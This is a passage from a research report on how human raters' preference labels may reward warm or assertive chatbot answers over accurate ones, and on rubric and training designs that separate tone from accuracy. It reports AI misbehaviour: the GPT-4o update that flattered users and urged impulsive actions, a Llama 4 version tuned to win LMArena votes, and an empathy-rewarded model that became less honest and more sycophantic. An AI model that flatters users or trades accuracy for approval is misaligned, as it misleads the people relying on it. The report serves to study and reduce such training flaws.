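| TriviaQA (trivia) | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Neutral training reduced accuracy in all nine cases. The warm model was less accurate than the neutral model in four cases, more accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

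Shi and colleagues' result weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. They tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, where tone can do little to change an answer, while Ibrahim and colleagues scored free-text replies. On trivia, which they also tested with open questions, Shi and colleagues found that warm training did worse than neutral training in two of the three models. The neutral models also learned from ChatGPT's original replies, while the warm ones learned from rewrites. If rewriting improved the replies in other ways, it could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth.

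Some of their other results suggest that warmth does reduce accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any training that could have caused a drop, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. But the first instruction raised Llama's score on mathematics problems from 39% to 65%, possibly because a longer prompt led it to work through the steps.

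In the experiment closest to RLHF, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for empathy. The model became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts, less honest about its beliefs and slightly more sycophantic. They call the result preliminary because they did only one run on one model.

Two other tests also gave mixed results. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training that made models warmer slightly reduced their scores on a general knowledge test. The paper calls this consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues, although most of the warm models Ibrahim and colleagues tested kept their scores on the same test. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. Agreeable personas made some models much more sycophantic, but in others the link was absent or reversed.

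Warmth can probably reduce accuracy, especially when a user states a false belief, but the size of the effect is unsettled. A better control would be to rewrite the same replies in a neutral tone, so that the two versions differ only in warmth, and then test the models with open questions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

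The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

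User feedback also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new version, and the company's other tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well. If the people who supply the training signal also judge the result, a flaw they enjoy can get through both training and testing.

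It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of sycophancy with and without the new signal. It also did not separate friendliness from agreement, so the case is better evidence about sycophancy than about warmth.

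### Llama 4 on LMArena

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced a new family of models and reported that an "experimental chat version" of one, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 1417 on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second on the site, but users noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled replies.

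LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. It changed its rules and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the entry experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. When the unmodified model entered the ranking, it placed below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin.

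The difference in rank shows that a developer can win many more votes by tuning a model for voters, but not how much of the gain came from tone. In LMArena's audit of tone, described earlier, the experimental version dropped in rank after Chen and colleagues controlled for formatting, tone and emojis. Its style therefore accounted for some of its success, although warmth was only one part of that style.

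Meta did not explain how it tuned the experimental version, so nobody outside the company can say whether it trained on preference labels, used a reward model or wrote different instructions. It also published no comparison of how often the two versions were right. Without one, the votes can't show whether people accepted more errors from the friendlier model or just enjoyed talking to it more.

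## Whether separate rating scales record separate judgements

A developer who worries that preference labels reflect tone as well as accuracy can ask raters for separate scores for qualities such as friendliness and accuracy. This helps only if raters judge each quality separately. A rater who forms one general impression can give it as both scores, and the accuracy score then adds nothing to the friendliness score. The single factor behind HUMAINE's five ratings may have come from this habit, or from answers that were good in several ways at once. To find out which, researchers need evidence besides the ratings, such as a fact-check or a deliberate change to the answers.

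### Answers to the wrong prompt

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether crowdworkers can judge specific errors separately. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevance. A separate group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

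The people who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, which correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the separate group's ratings did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that the list of errors changed what people counted as quality. It could also be a halo effect, in which each person's general impression shaped both sets of answers.

In the separate group's ratings, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. People may care more about getting an answer than about whether it is correct. The raters may also have missed most of the factual errors.

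To check that raters were paying attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. The swap makes the answer irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true. The researchers instructed raters to judge factual errors regardless of the request, to judge each kind of error separately, and to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Raters still marked these answers as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find faults in it.

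Some raters may instead have misunderstood the question. If a description of a kettle appeared under a request about a toaster, they may have marked "holds 1.7 litres" as inaccurate because it is false of the toaster. This explanation works less well for ratings of self-contradiction, because whether a description contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt.

Raters did not mark these answers down for repetition, refusal or formatting, so the bad impression did not affect every rating. Those faults are easy to see, while a factual error takes work to find. Raters also agreed much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). They may rely on a general impression mainly where checking is difficult.

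### Errors in assertive answers

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions about style. One was to sound cautious and uncertain, and another was to sound authoritative, as if the model knew the topic very well. Two more were to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of them. The table shows the percentage of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

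| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, but by the researchers' count the assertive answers were wrong about twice as often. The same crowdworkers would therefore have rated the assertive answers higher on an accuracy scale.

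The researchers' figures are imprecise. The 300 answers included only about 60 per instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to about 6 and 14 wrong answers, and the difference could be chance. The result about the crowd is a little stronger. The gap between crowd and researchers grew from about 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, and by a rough calculation the increase is slightly more than twice its standard error. The researchers could also see each answer's tone and had a hypothesis about it, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

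Assertiveness signals competence, not warmth. The theory predicts that it will affect judged accuracy more than friendliness does, because accuracy is closer to competence. The small effect of warmth on perceived competence in Kadambi and colleagues' study fits this prediction loosely. Sounding competent may therefore distort accuracy ratings more than sounding friendly, but the studies used different answers and questions, so comparing them can't confirm this.

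The assertive instruction may also have made some answers warmer. One model's assertive reply to a question about how to make sloe gin began with "Ah, sloe gin!" and an assurance that it would be delighted to help. Its ordinary reply included a warning that making sloe gin at home might be illegal. A better experiment would vary assertiveness and friendliness separately while keeping the claims the same.

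### Later evidence

These experiments used models from 2023, whose mistakes were probably easier to find than those of current models. Crowds might do worse now, because they have less to notice in an answer with one subtle error.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how a scale can record something other than its label. Three people rated emotionally expressive writing by eight systems. A system's average rating correlated at 0.90 with its average number of emojis, and each extra emoji went with a rise of about 0.16 points. Emojis do express emotion, so the raters weren't necessarily wrong to count them. But someone who used the scores to judge how well the systems write would mostly be ranking them by emoji use. The three raters also disagreed widely about how the systems ranked.

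Language models used as judges have the same difficulty. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, used texts that people had scored on several qualities, such as relevance and fluency. For each quality, they separated the texts whose score on that quality was close to their other scores from the texts whose score was far from them. A judge that assesses each quality separately should match the human scores about equally well in both groups, while a judge that relies on a general impression should match them less well in the second group.

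Ten language models judged summaries, conversations and stories. Every model did significantly worse on the divergent texts for at least some qualities. Telling three of the models to ignore the other qualities made little difference. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average drop in correlation with the human scores was 0.183 without this instruction and 0.186 with it. The results for the other two changed just as little.

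Li and Chaturvedi think the human scores themselves are unlikely to contain a halo effect, because human raters agreed with one another about equally in both groups. However, raters can also agree because they share the same halo effect. If a fluent summary seems more relevant than it is to every rater, they will agree on a relevance score that is too high.

This matters for the audits of preference labels, since most of them used a language model to score tone and substance. In HUMAINE, the language model's scores for sycophancy and substance were almost uncorrelated, but that doesn't show that either set of scores was accurate.

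### The correlations in HelpSteer2

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a public dataset from the chip company Nvidia. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each answer. The table shows how the other scales correlated with helpfulness in this dataset and in its predecessor.

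| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

With a correlation of 0.94, the correctness score is nearly a copy of the helpfulness score. Much of this could be true halo, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. The definitions also overlap. Raters could give the top mark for correctness only if the answer included all necessary details and completed any task the prompt set, so an accurate but incomplete answer would lose marks on both scales. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correlation rose from 0.85 because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so how helpful they were depended on their factual accuracy.

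True halo probably can't account for all of the correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores. After the dataset's makers had removed outlying scores, two raters' scores for the same answer agreed at about 0.79 on each scale, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The standard formula for averaging gives the mean of three raters' scores a reliability of about 3 × 0.79/(1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. If raters' mistakes on the two scales were unrelated, the averages could not correlate at more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing.

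The observed 0.94 is slightly higher, so raters who overrated an answer's helpfulness probably tended to overrate its correctness too. That could be a halo effect, but misreading the prompt would also cause related mistakes on both scales. The difference is small, and the calculation treats the published agreement figure as an ordinary reliability.

The raters did not always give an answer the same score on every scale. Verbosity was almost uncorrelated with helpfulness. Coherence was only moderately correlated with it, partly because most answers scored near the maximum for coherence. The guidelines showed raters how helpfulness and correctness can differ. In one example, the prompt asks for a yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 on both scales, while a full sentence saying the same thing gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness.

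The same raters also said which of the two answers to each prompt they preferred, and by how much. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found that these preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. On a benchmark that tests whether a model picks the better answer overall, a reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 and one trained on all five scales scored 92.4. The other four scales didn't improve the model's overall choices, but the benchmark didn't test whether they helped it tell one quality from another.

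None of the five scales measures warmth. HelpSteer2 shows that scores on a scale with its own name and definition can end up almost identical to the overall rating, but it doesn't show whether a friendly tone would affect the correctness score.

### Measuring two qualities in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, propose a check that suits this problem. They point out that any score depends partly on the quality being measured and partly on the method of measuring it. Halo effects in ratings were the first known example of a method distorting scores. To separate the two influences, a researcher has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare the correlations.

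Suppose crowd raters score several hundred chatbot answers for warmth and accuracy. Separately, experts rate each answer's tone, and fact-checkers look up its claims. The table gives invented correlations between the four measures.

| | Crowd warmth | Crowd accuracy | Expert tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd accuracy | 0.60 | | |
| Expert tone | 0.70 | 0.40 | |
| Checked accuracy | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

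Campbell and Fiske first require that two measures of the same quality agree. Here the crowd's warmth ratings correlate at 0.70 with the experts' tone ratings, and the crowd's accuracy ratings correlate at 0.45 with the fact-checks. These correlations should also be higher than those between measures that differ in both quality and method. Those are 0.40 and 0.20, so the accuracy correlation meets this requirement only narrowly.

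A measure should also correlate more with another measure of the same quality than with a different quality measured in the same way. The crowd's accuracy ratings fail this test. They correlate at 0.45 with checked accuracy but at 0.60 with the crowd's own warmth ratings, so they tell a researcher more about how warm the crowd found an answer than about whether it was right. (A fourth requirement, that the qualities show the same pattern of relations under every method, needs at least three qualities.)

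Warm answers are a little more accurate, at 0.15, but the crowd rates them as if the link were much stronger, which suggests a halo effect. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* suggests that raters exaggerate the link between two qualities only when the real link is weak. The link between warmth and accuracy may be weak in chatbots, since the analysis of Chatbot Arena votes found no clear link between warmth and competence.

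Failures like this are common. Campbell and Fiske reproduce results from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The test had a reliability of 0.38, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. But correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the 0.12 only to about 0.22, so the children's ratings still look mostly like a general opinion of each classmate.

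### Why the correlations are not proof

Unreliability could also distort the correlation of 0.15 in the invented example. If fact-checkers examine only one claim per answer, they will miss many errors, and the correlation will be too low. But unreliability alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.60 to 0.15 only if the expert ratings and fact-checks each had a reliability of about 0.25. A researcher could check for this by having a second team repeat some of the ratings and fact-checks.

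Other explanations are harder to exclude. The crowd may count completeness as part of accuracy, as the HelpSteer2 guidelines do, and warm answers may in fact be more complete. Assertive wording could make an answer seem both friendlier and more accurate. Some people give high scores to everything, which raises the correlation between two scales even if tone has no effect. Judd and colleagues found this pattern in ratings of faces.

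Conversely, answers that seem accurate could come across as warmer. Kadambi and colleagues found that competence raised perceived warmth more than warmth raised perceived competence. A correlation of 0.60 could result from either effect.

A simpler version of the check treats each rater as a separate method. The researcher correlates one person's warmth rating of an answer with another person's accuracy rating of the same answer. If the correlation is 0.60 within raters but 0.30 between them, about half of the within-rater correlation comes from individual impressions or generous scoring. The remaining 0.30 may still include a halo effect, because the same friendly sentence can influence both people.

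### Three further checks

Comparing accuracy scores for warm and neutral versions of the same claims can show whether a warm tone raises the scores. True halo can't explain a reliable difference, because both versions are equally accurate. An average difference of zero is less conclusive, since warmth may raise some raters' scores and lower others'.

The researcher can also test whether the accuracy score still predicts checked errors after controlling for the warmth score. In the invented example, this control lowers the correlation between crowd and checked accuracy only from 0.45 to 0.42. The accuracy scale therefore records a separate judgement, even though it failed one of Campbell and Fiske's tests. If the original correlation had been 0.12, the accuracy score would have added nothing to what the warmth score already predicted.

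The same regression can be used to correct the crowd's accuracy score. With all measures in standard deviations, the best prediction of checked accuracy is 0.52 times the accuracy score minus 0.11 times the warmth score. The weight on warmth is negative even though warm answers are slightly more accurate on average. Of two answers with the same accuracy score, the one rated warmer is more likely to be wrong, as you would expect from a halo effect.

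Researchers can also check whether raters ever score warmth and accuracy in opposite directions. Someone who recognises the error in the warm rice answer should rate it higher than the plain one for warmth and lower for accuracy. A rater who never does this across dozens of similar pairs is probably recording a single judgement. The flips in HUMAINE, where a rating favoured the losing answer, suggest that many participants could separate an answer's qualities at least sometimes.

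Opposite scores don't show that a rater is careful. Someone who clicks at random will produce them in about half of all pairs without ties. A compensation effect could also produce them, if raters assume that the blunter answer is more expert.

### Whether a low correlation means better rating

Research on job ratings has given little support to psychologists' long-held view that high correlations between scales are a sign of poor rating. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with 1,096 participants, compared measures of supposed rater errors, including halo, with measures of how accurate the ratings were. The average correlation was 0.05, and no condition in the studies made it stronger. Balzer and Sulsky (1992) add in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* that researchers did not agree on a definition of halo. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* disputes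 the traditional assumptions that halo is common and harmful.

The other side of the dispute holds that correlations can hide a halo effect. Several studies had found "negative halo", in which ratings were less correlated than the real qualities. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalysed two sets of data and argued that this can happen even when raters show a halo effect, because other errors in their ratings lower the correlation. Suppose two qualities correlate at 0.50, and a general impression raises the correlation between raters' judgements of them to 0.70. If random error leaves each rating with a reliability of 0.6, the recorded correlation is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, which is below the true 0.50, so the raters would seem to separate the qualities too sharply even though they are confusing them.

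Both sides give reasons to distrust the correlation between scales as a measure of rating quality. Comparing ratings with known answers is a better test. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* judged 146 students' ratings of filmed job performances against the average rating that 14 experts gave each performance. Chatbot developers can often use a stricter standard, since many claims are either true or false.

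An invented example shows how the two tests can disagree. Two raters mark 100 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Half the answers are warm, and half of both the warm answers and the rest are correct. One rater decides by tossing a coin. The other knows the subject but trusts warm answers too much.

| | Coin-tosser | Knowledgeable but trusting rater |
|---|---|---|
| Warm answers marked accurate | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
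| Plain answers marked accurate | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correlation between warmth and "accurate" | 0 | 0.20 |
| Wrong warm answers marked accurate | About 12 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Wrong plain answers marked accurate | About 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Answers marked correctly | 50 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

A developer who chose raters for the lowest correlation between scales would keep the rater who tosses a coin and dismiss the better one. Checking the ratings against the facts would lead the developer to keep the better rater instead.

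The total of 86 does not show that 10 of the trusting rater's 14 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers written in a warm tone. Another rater could make 14 mistakes spread evenly between warm and plain answers. Random mistakes mostly add noise to a reward model, while mistakes that favour warm answers slightly raise the reward for warmth, which training can amplify. Developers who test raters on known answers therefore need to count mistakes separately for each tone.

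## Rubric designs that keep tone apart from accuracy

A developer whose raters forgive errors in friendly answers can reword the questions, change how raters work through the answers, or train and choose raters differently. Psychologists have tried many such remedies on job performance ratings, but almost no one has tested them on warm and plain versions of the same chatbot answer. A form that helps people rate a manager's tact separately from her judgement might not help them notice a factual mistake in a cheerful chatbot answer.

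### Asking about claims instead of impressions

Many rating forms ask how "helpful" an answer is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one rater may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If "helpful" means emotionally supportive, a warm but wrong answer can deserve a high mark. A rating of "competent" is no better as a measure of accuracy, because it records the rater's impression of the speaker.

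A question about accuracy should point to something the rater can look up. For the rice answers, "Is the advice competent?" could become "Does the advice agree with the food-safety guidance on the right?" The new question has a correct answer, so the developer can also find out which raters get it wrong. Such questions take longer to write, and they don't suit requests for a poem or a wedding speech, because those contain few claims to check.

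The form should also let raters say that they couldn't check a claim. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the pattern of answers changes sharply when "I don't know" is an option. A rater who has to call an unfamiliar claim true or false may judge it by how it sounds. The extra option lets her avoid guessing, though a rater in a hurry may overuse it. No one appears to have tested whether this option weakens the effect of a warm tone.

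### Scales that describe behaviour

Each point on a behaviourally anchored scale describes something a person at that level might do. Smith and Kendall published the method in 1963, in *Retranslation of Expectations*. People who know the job write examples of good and bad behaviour for each quality being rated. A second group sees the examples without labels and decides which quality each one illustrates. The developers discard an example if the group's members disagree with each other or choose a different quality from the one intended. Judges rate how good or bad the remaining examples are, and the developers keep those on which the judges agree.

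The sorting step could be useful for chatbots. "Explains the risk patiently" describes both tone and content, so some people would sort it under warmth and others under accuracy, and the developer would drop it. "Gives a storage time that matches the guidance" belongs only under accuracy.

Raters can find these scales awkward, because the behaviour they saw may match none of the anchors, or two at once. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) instead took a form for rating managers and added a definition of each quality, with examples of effective and ineffective behaviour that were not tied to particular scores. Supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers on the old form and, in later years, 190 others on the new one. The average correlation between qualities, after allowing for differences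 between the two groups of raters, fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

That average ignores whether the correlations were positive or negative. Ten of the 21 were negative on the old form, and two were on the new form. With the signs kept, the average rises from 0.28 to 0.36. The correlation between problem solving and interpersonal sensitivity, perhaps the closest pair to competence and warmth, went from −0.32 to 0.24. The new form made the qualities less strongly related, but it did not simply remove a halo effect. The share of variation that depended on whether supervisors or subordinates did the rating, which includes each group's general impression of a manager, barely changed (32% and 30%).

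A second experiment by Hoffman and colleagues is more convincing because it compared students' ratings with those of three trained experts. They randomly divided 151 students into three groups, who watched two videotaped meetings and rated the manager in each. All three groups had written definitions of the qualities they were rating. One group's form also had examples of good and bad behaviour, another group received 45 minutes of training, and the third had neither. On a measure of how closely students' ratings followed the experts' ratings, the group with examples scored 1.03, the trained group 0.92 and the third group 0.62. The first two scores were not significantly different, so the printed examples did about as well as the training on this measure.

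Badly chosen examples on a rating scale can mislead raters. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people rated videotaped lectures on scales whose examples described things the lecturer had done that were untypical of the lecture as a whole. The ratings shifted towards the examples whether people read the scale before or after watching, which suggests that the examples influenced what people remembered rather than what they noticed. If an accuracy scale gives "names an official source" as an example of a top answer, raters may give top marks to an answer that names an official source but misreports what it says.

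A scale written for one job may also work less well in another. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a Smith–Kendall scale developed in a different setting with a plain numbered scale. Raters using the Smith–Kendall scale agreed slightly more and felt more confident, but those using the plain scale were less lenient and distinguished better between the people they rated. A developer who reuses food-safety anchors for legal questions might get raters who agree more and feel more confident but judge no better.

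Reviews of this research have often concluded that a scale's format matters little. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* says this about the studies it cites. Hoffman and colleagues reply that most such studies judged formats by how much they reduced halo and similar errors, a poor guide to accuracy. They still describe the effects they found as generally small to moderate. None of these studies varied the warmth of the person being rated while holding ability constant.

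### Lists of yes-or-no criteria

A checklist replaces the scale with statements that are either true of an answer or not. Hosking and colleagues used yes-or-no questions, and their raters still marked irrelevant answers as less factual. But their question about facts was broad, asking whether anything in the response was incorrect. For the rice answers, a narrower criterion would be "Says that reheating does not make the rice safe". A rater can mark it without knowing any microbiology, because the person who wrote the criterion has supplied the fact.

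OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, has some criteria for medical facts and others for communication, so a developer can score the two separately. Doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets.

Narrow criteria should leave less room for a halo effect, since the rater only has to check whether a statement is present, not whether it is true. No one seems to have tested this by comparing narrow and broad criteria on answers that differ in warmth. The main drawback is the expert time needed to write new criteria for every prompt. Checklists also miss errors that their writers didn't foresee. For example, an answer could meet the criterion about reheating and still include the false claim that cooked rice keeps for a month in the fridge. A form therefore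 still needs a general question about other false claims, and raters' responses to it may be as open to a halo effect as their ratings on broad criteria.

Long definitions are another way to make a question precise, but raters don't always apply them. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which people label conversations by type of harm, using a detailed written definition of each type. The researchers examined 91 conversations on which the majority of human raters disagreed with the majority of three language models about the user's intent. Some raters had put a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of judging it against the definition. Others had flagged anything that looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the steps in the definition.

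By analogy, a rater with a page-long definition of accuracy might still react to how an answer sounds. The researchers prefer language models for this work because a model rereads the current definition for every conversation, whereas retraining people after each revision costs too much. Rereading may solve the problem of unread definitions, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will judge each quality separately. The language models that Li and Chaturvedi tested mixed up qualities even when told to judge one and ignore the others.

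### The order of work

A rater who checks the facts before reading the whole answer has less chance to form an impression from its tone. The developer could show her a list of the answer's claims and reveal the full text only after she has marked them true or false. Research on hiring gives this some support. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which asking people to commit to specific criteria before a mock hiring decision eliminated gender discrimination.

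Checking accuracy first may distort later ratings. Someone who has just judged an answer wrong may find its friendliness irritating. Overall preferences may also change, and Hosking and colleagues reported this priming effect in their raters. A developer might welcome that change, but the labels would no longer reflect what users prefer when they haven't checked.

Another option is to have each rater score every answer for accuracy before scoring any for warmth. The delay makes it harder to copy one score into the other, especially if the answers come in a different order the second time, but raters have to read everything twice. Judd and colleagues' studies of faces also suggest that scoring one quality at a time may prevent a compensation effect but might encourage a halo effect. Faces can't be fact-checked, so the order of scoring may matter less for answers with checkable claims.

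### Separate raters

Having different people rate each quality prevents a rater's score for warmth from influencing her score for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues did this with separate groups of raters, and let no one work in more than one group.

A separate group of raters who checked for errors still missed more of them in assertive answers, because they could see the assertive wording. Separate raters would be just as exposed to a friendly tone. Adding the error check also tripled the cost of rating a pair of answers, since Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for an overall rating and £0.60 for the check.

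Having raters score accuracy without also scoring warmth may be most useful for diagnosis. If their accuracy scores still depend on tone, the developer knows that the cause is the wording of the answers rather than the rating form.

### Hiding the tone from accuracy raters

The most direct remedy is to remove the tone before anyone judges accuracy. A language model rewrites each answer in a neutral style. Accuracy raters see only the rewrite, and other raters judge the warmth of the original. The warm rice answer might become "The rice is safe to eat if you reheat it until it is steaming all the way through." This version has no friendly wording to mislead the rater, so the false claim is easier to see.

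This works only if the rewriting doesn't change the claims. A language model might correct the answer by adding a warning about *Bacillus cereus*, and the chatbot would then get credit for a warning it never gave. The model might also drop a claim that the original expressed through its tone, such as "Enjoy your lunch," a pleasantry that implies the rice is safe to eat today. Cautious words such as "can" and "probably" are part of a claim and have to stay.

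A second person or model should therefore list the claims in both versions, without knowing which is the original, and flag any difference. The developer can test the rewriting beforehand by planting known errors in some answers. If all 200 planted errors are still there after rewriting, the process probably removes fewer than 3/200, or 1.5%, of such errors. Plain answers should be rewritten too, because otherwise any damage would affect only the warm ones, and raters might learn to recognise them.

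It is unclear whether anyone has tested neutral rewriting as a way of collecting accuracy labels. Yazan et al. and Ibrahim et al. rewrote answers to make them warmer instead. A simple test would have raters judge the accuracy of some answers in their original form and others after neutral rewriting, then check which set of judgements better matches a fact-check. Neutral rewriting can't help with votes from users, who have to read the chatbot's actual replies.

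### Sources and enough time

Even when the tone has been removed from an answer, a rater still has to know or look up whether reheating destroys a toxin. Hosking and colleagues' raters were told to look facts up but missed most of the factual errors, perhaps partly because they spent little time on each pair of answers. They were paid £0.60 a pair and earned a median of more than £13 an hour across the experiments, which implies that they typically took less than three minutes to read a prompt and two answers, look for several kinds of error and search the web.

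Raters therefore need more than permission to search. A developer can put the relevant passage next to the answer, so that checking takes seconds, and pay by the hour, so that careful raters don't lose money. But finding the passages takes work, and a passage can mislead raters if it is out of date or covers a different case. Raters may also learn to look for matching words. They might then accept an answer that repeats "reheat until steaming" from the guidance but leaves out the rest of the advice.

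Developers could also record how long each judgement takes. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) proposes using rating times to analyse halo effects in examiners' marks. A very quick accuracy score for a long answer is a reason to recheck the score, but a slow one is little evidence of careful checking, because the rater may have taken a break.

If the halo effect is strongest when raters know least about a topic, giving them sources may matter more than any change to the rating scale. No study seems to have varied raters' access to sources, the time they have and the warmth of the answers together.

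### Warnings and training

The simplest way to train raters is to explain the halo effect and ask them to avoid it. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) gave some of 123 students training designed to reduce rating errors. Each student then used one of five rating formats to rate videotaped actors, whose level of performance was scripted. Training reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs in the tapes, but did not make the ratings more accurate. No format was consistently the best. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that such training had virtually no effect on accuracy in earlier studies.

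The knowledgeable but trusting rater from the earlier example shows how this can happen. She marked 35 of 50 warm answers accurate, although only 25 were, and judged 86 of 100 answers correctly overall. Suppose that after a warning she marks ten fewer warm answers accurate but, unable to tell which ones she was wrong about, picks the ten at random. About seven of them will be correct answers and three will be wrong ones. She now marks 25 warm answers and 25 plain answers accurate, so the correlation between warmth and her accuracy marks, which was the visible sign of a halo effect, falls from 0.20 to zero. But her ratings are worse, because she now judges only about 82 answers correctly.

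Frame-of-reference training teaches raters what each score means instead of which errors to avoid. In the version Hoffman and colleagues used, a trainer read out the definitions and described behaviour at different levels. The students then rated a practice video and discussed their ratings as a group, and the trainer explained why the manager deserved a particular score on each quality.

*Rater training for performance appraisal*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt, compared frame-of-reference training with training against rating errors, training on the qualities to be rated, and training in observing behaviour. *Rater training revisited*, a 2012 update by Roch, Woehr and colleagues, included more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Part of the benefit seems to come from practice, since *Rater training* found that repeated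 practice ratings improved accuracy. It also warned that earlier studies had lacked rigorous control groups, which makes it easier for training to look effective.

For chatbots, the practice set should include warm and plain answers, with half of each kind wrong. If all the wrong answers were warm, raters might learn to distrust friendliness, as the warned rater did. After each rating, the trainer would show the fact-check and explain the score, so raters who had trusted a wrong warm answer would see which false claim they had missed.

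The evidence from job ratings may not carry over fully to chatbots. Accuracy in those studies usually means agreement with experts who watched the same tape. Training can teach a rater how experts use a scale, but not every fact that a chatbot might get wrong. Training also takes time, about 45 minutes in Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, and the developer has to repeat it for new raters and new definitions.

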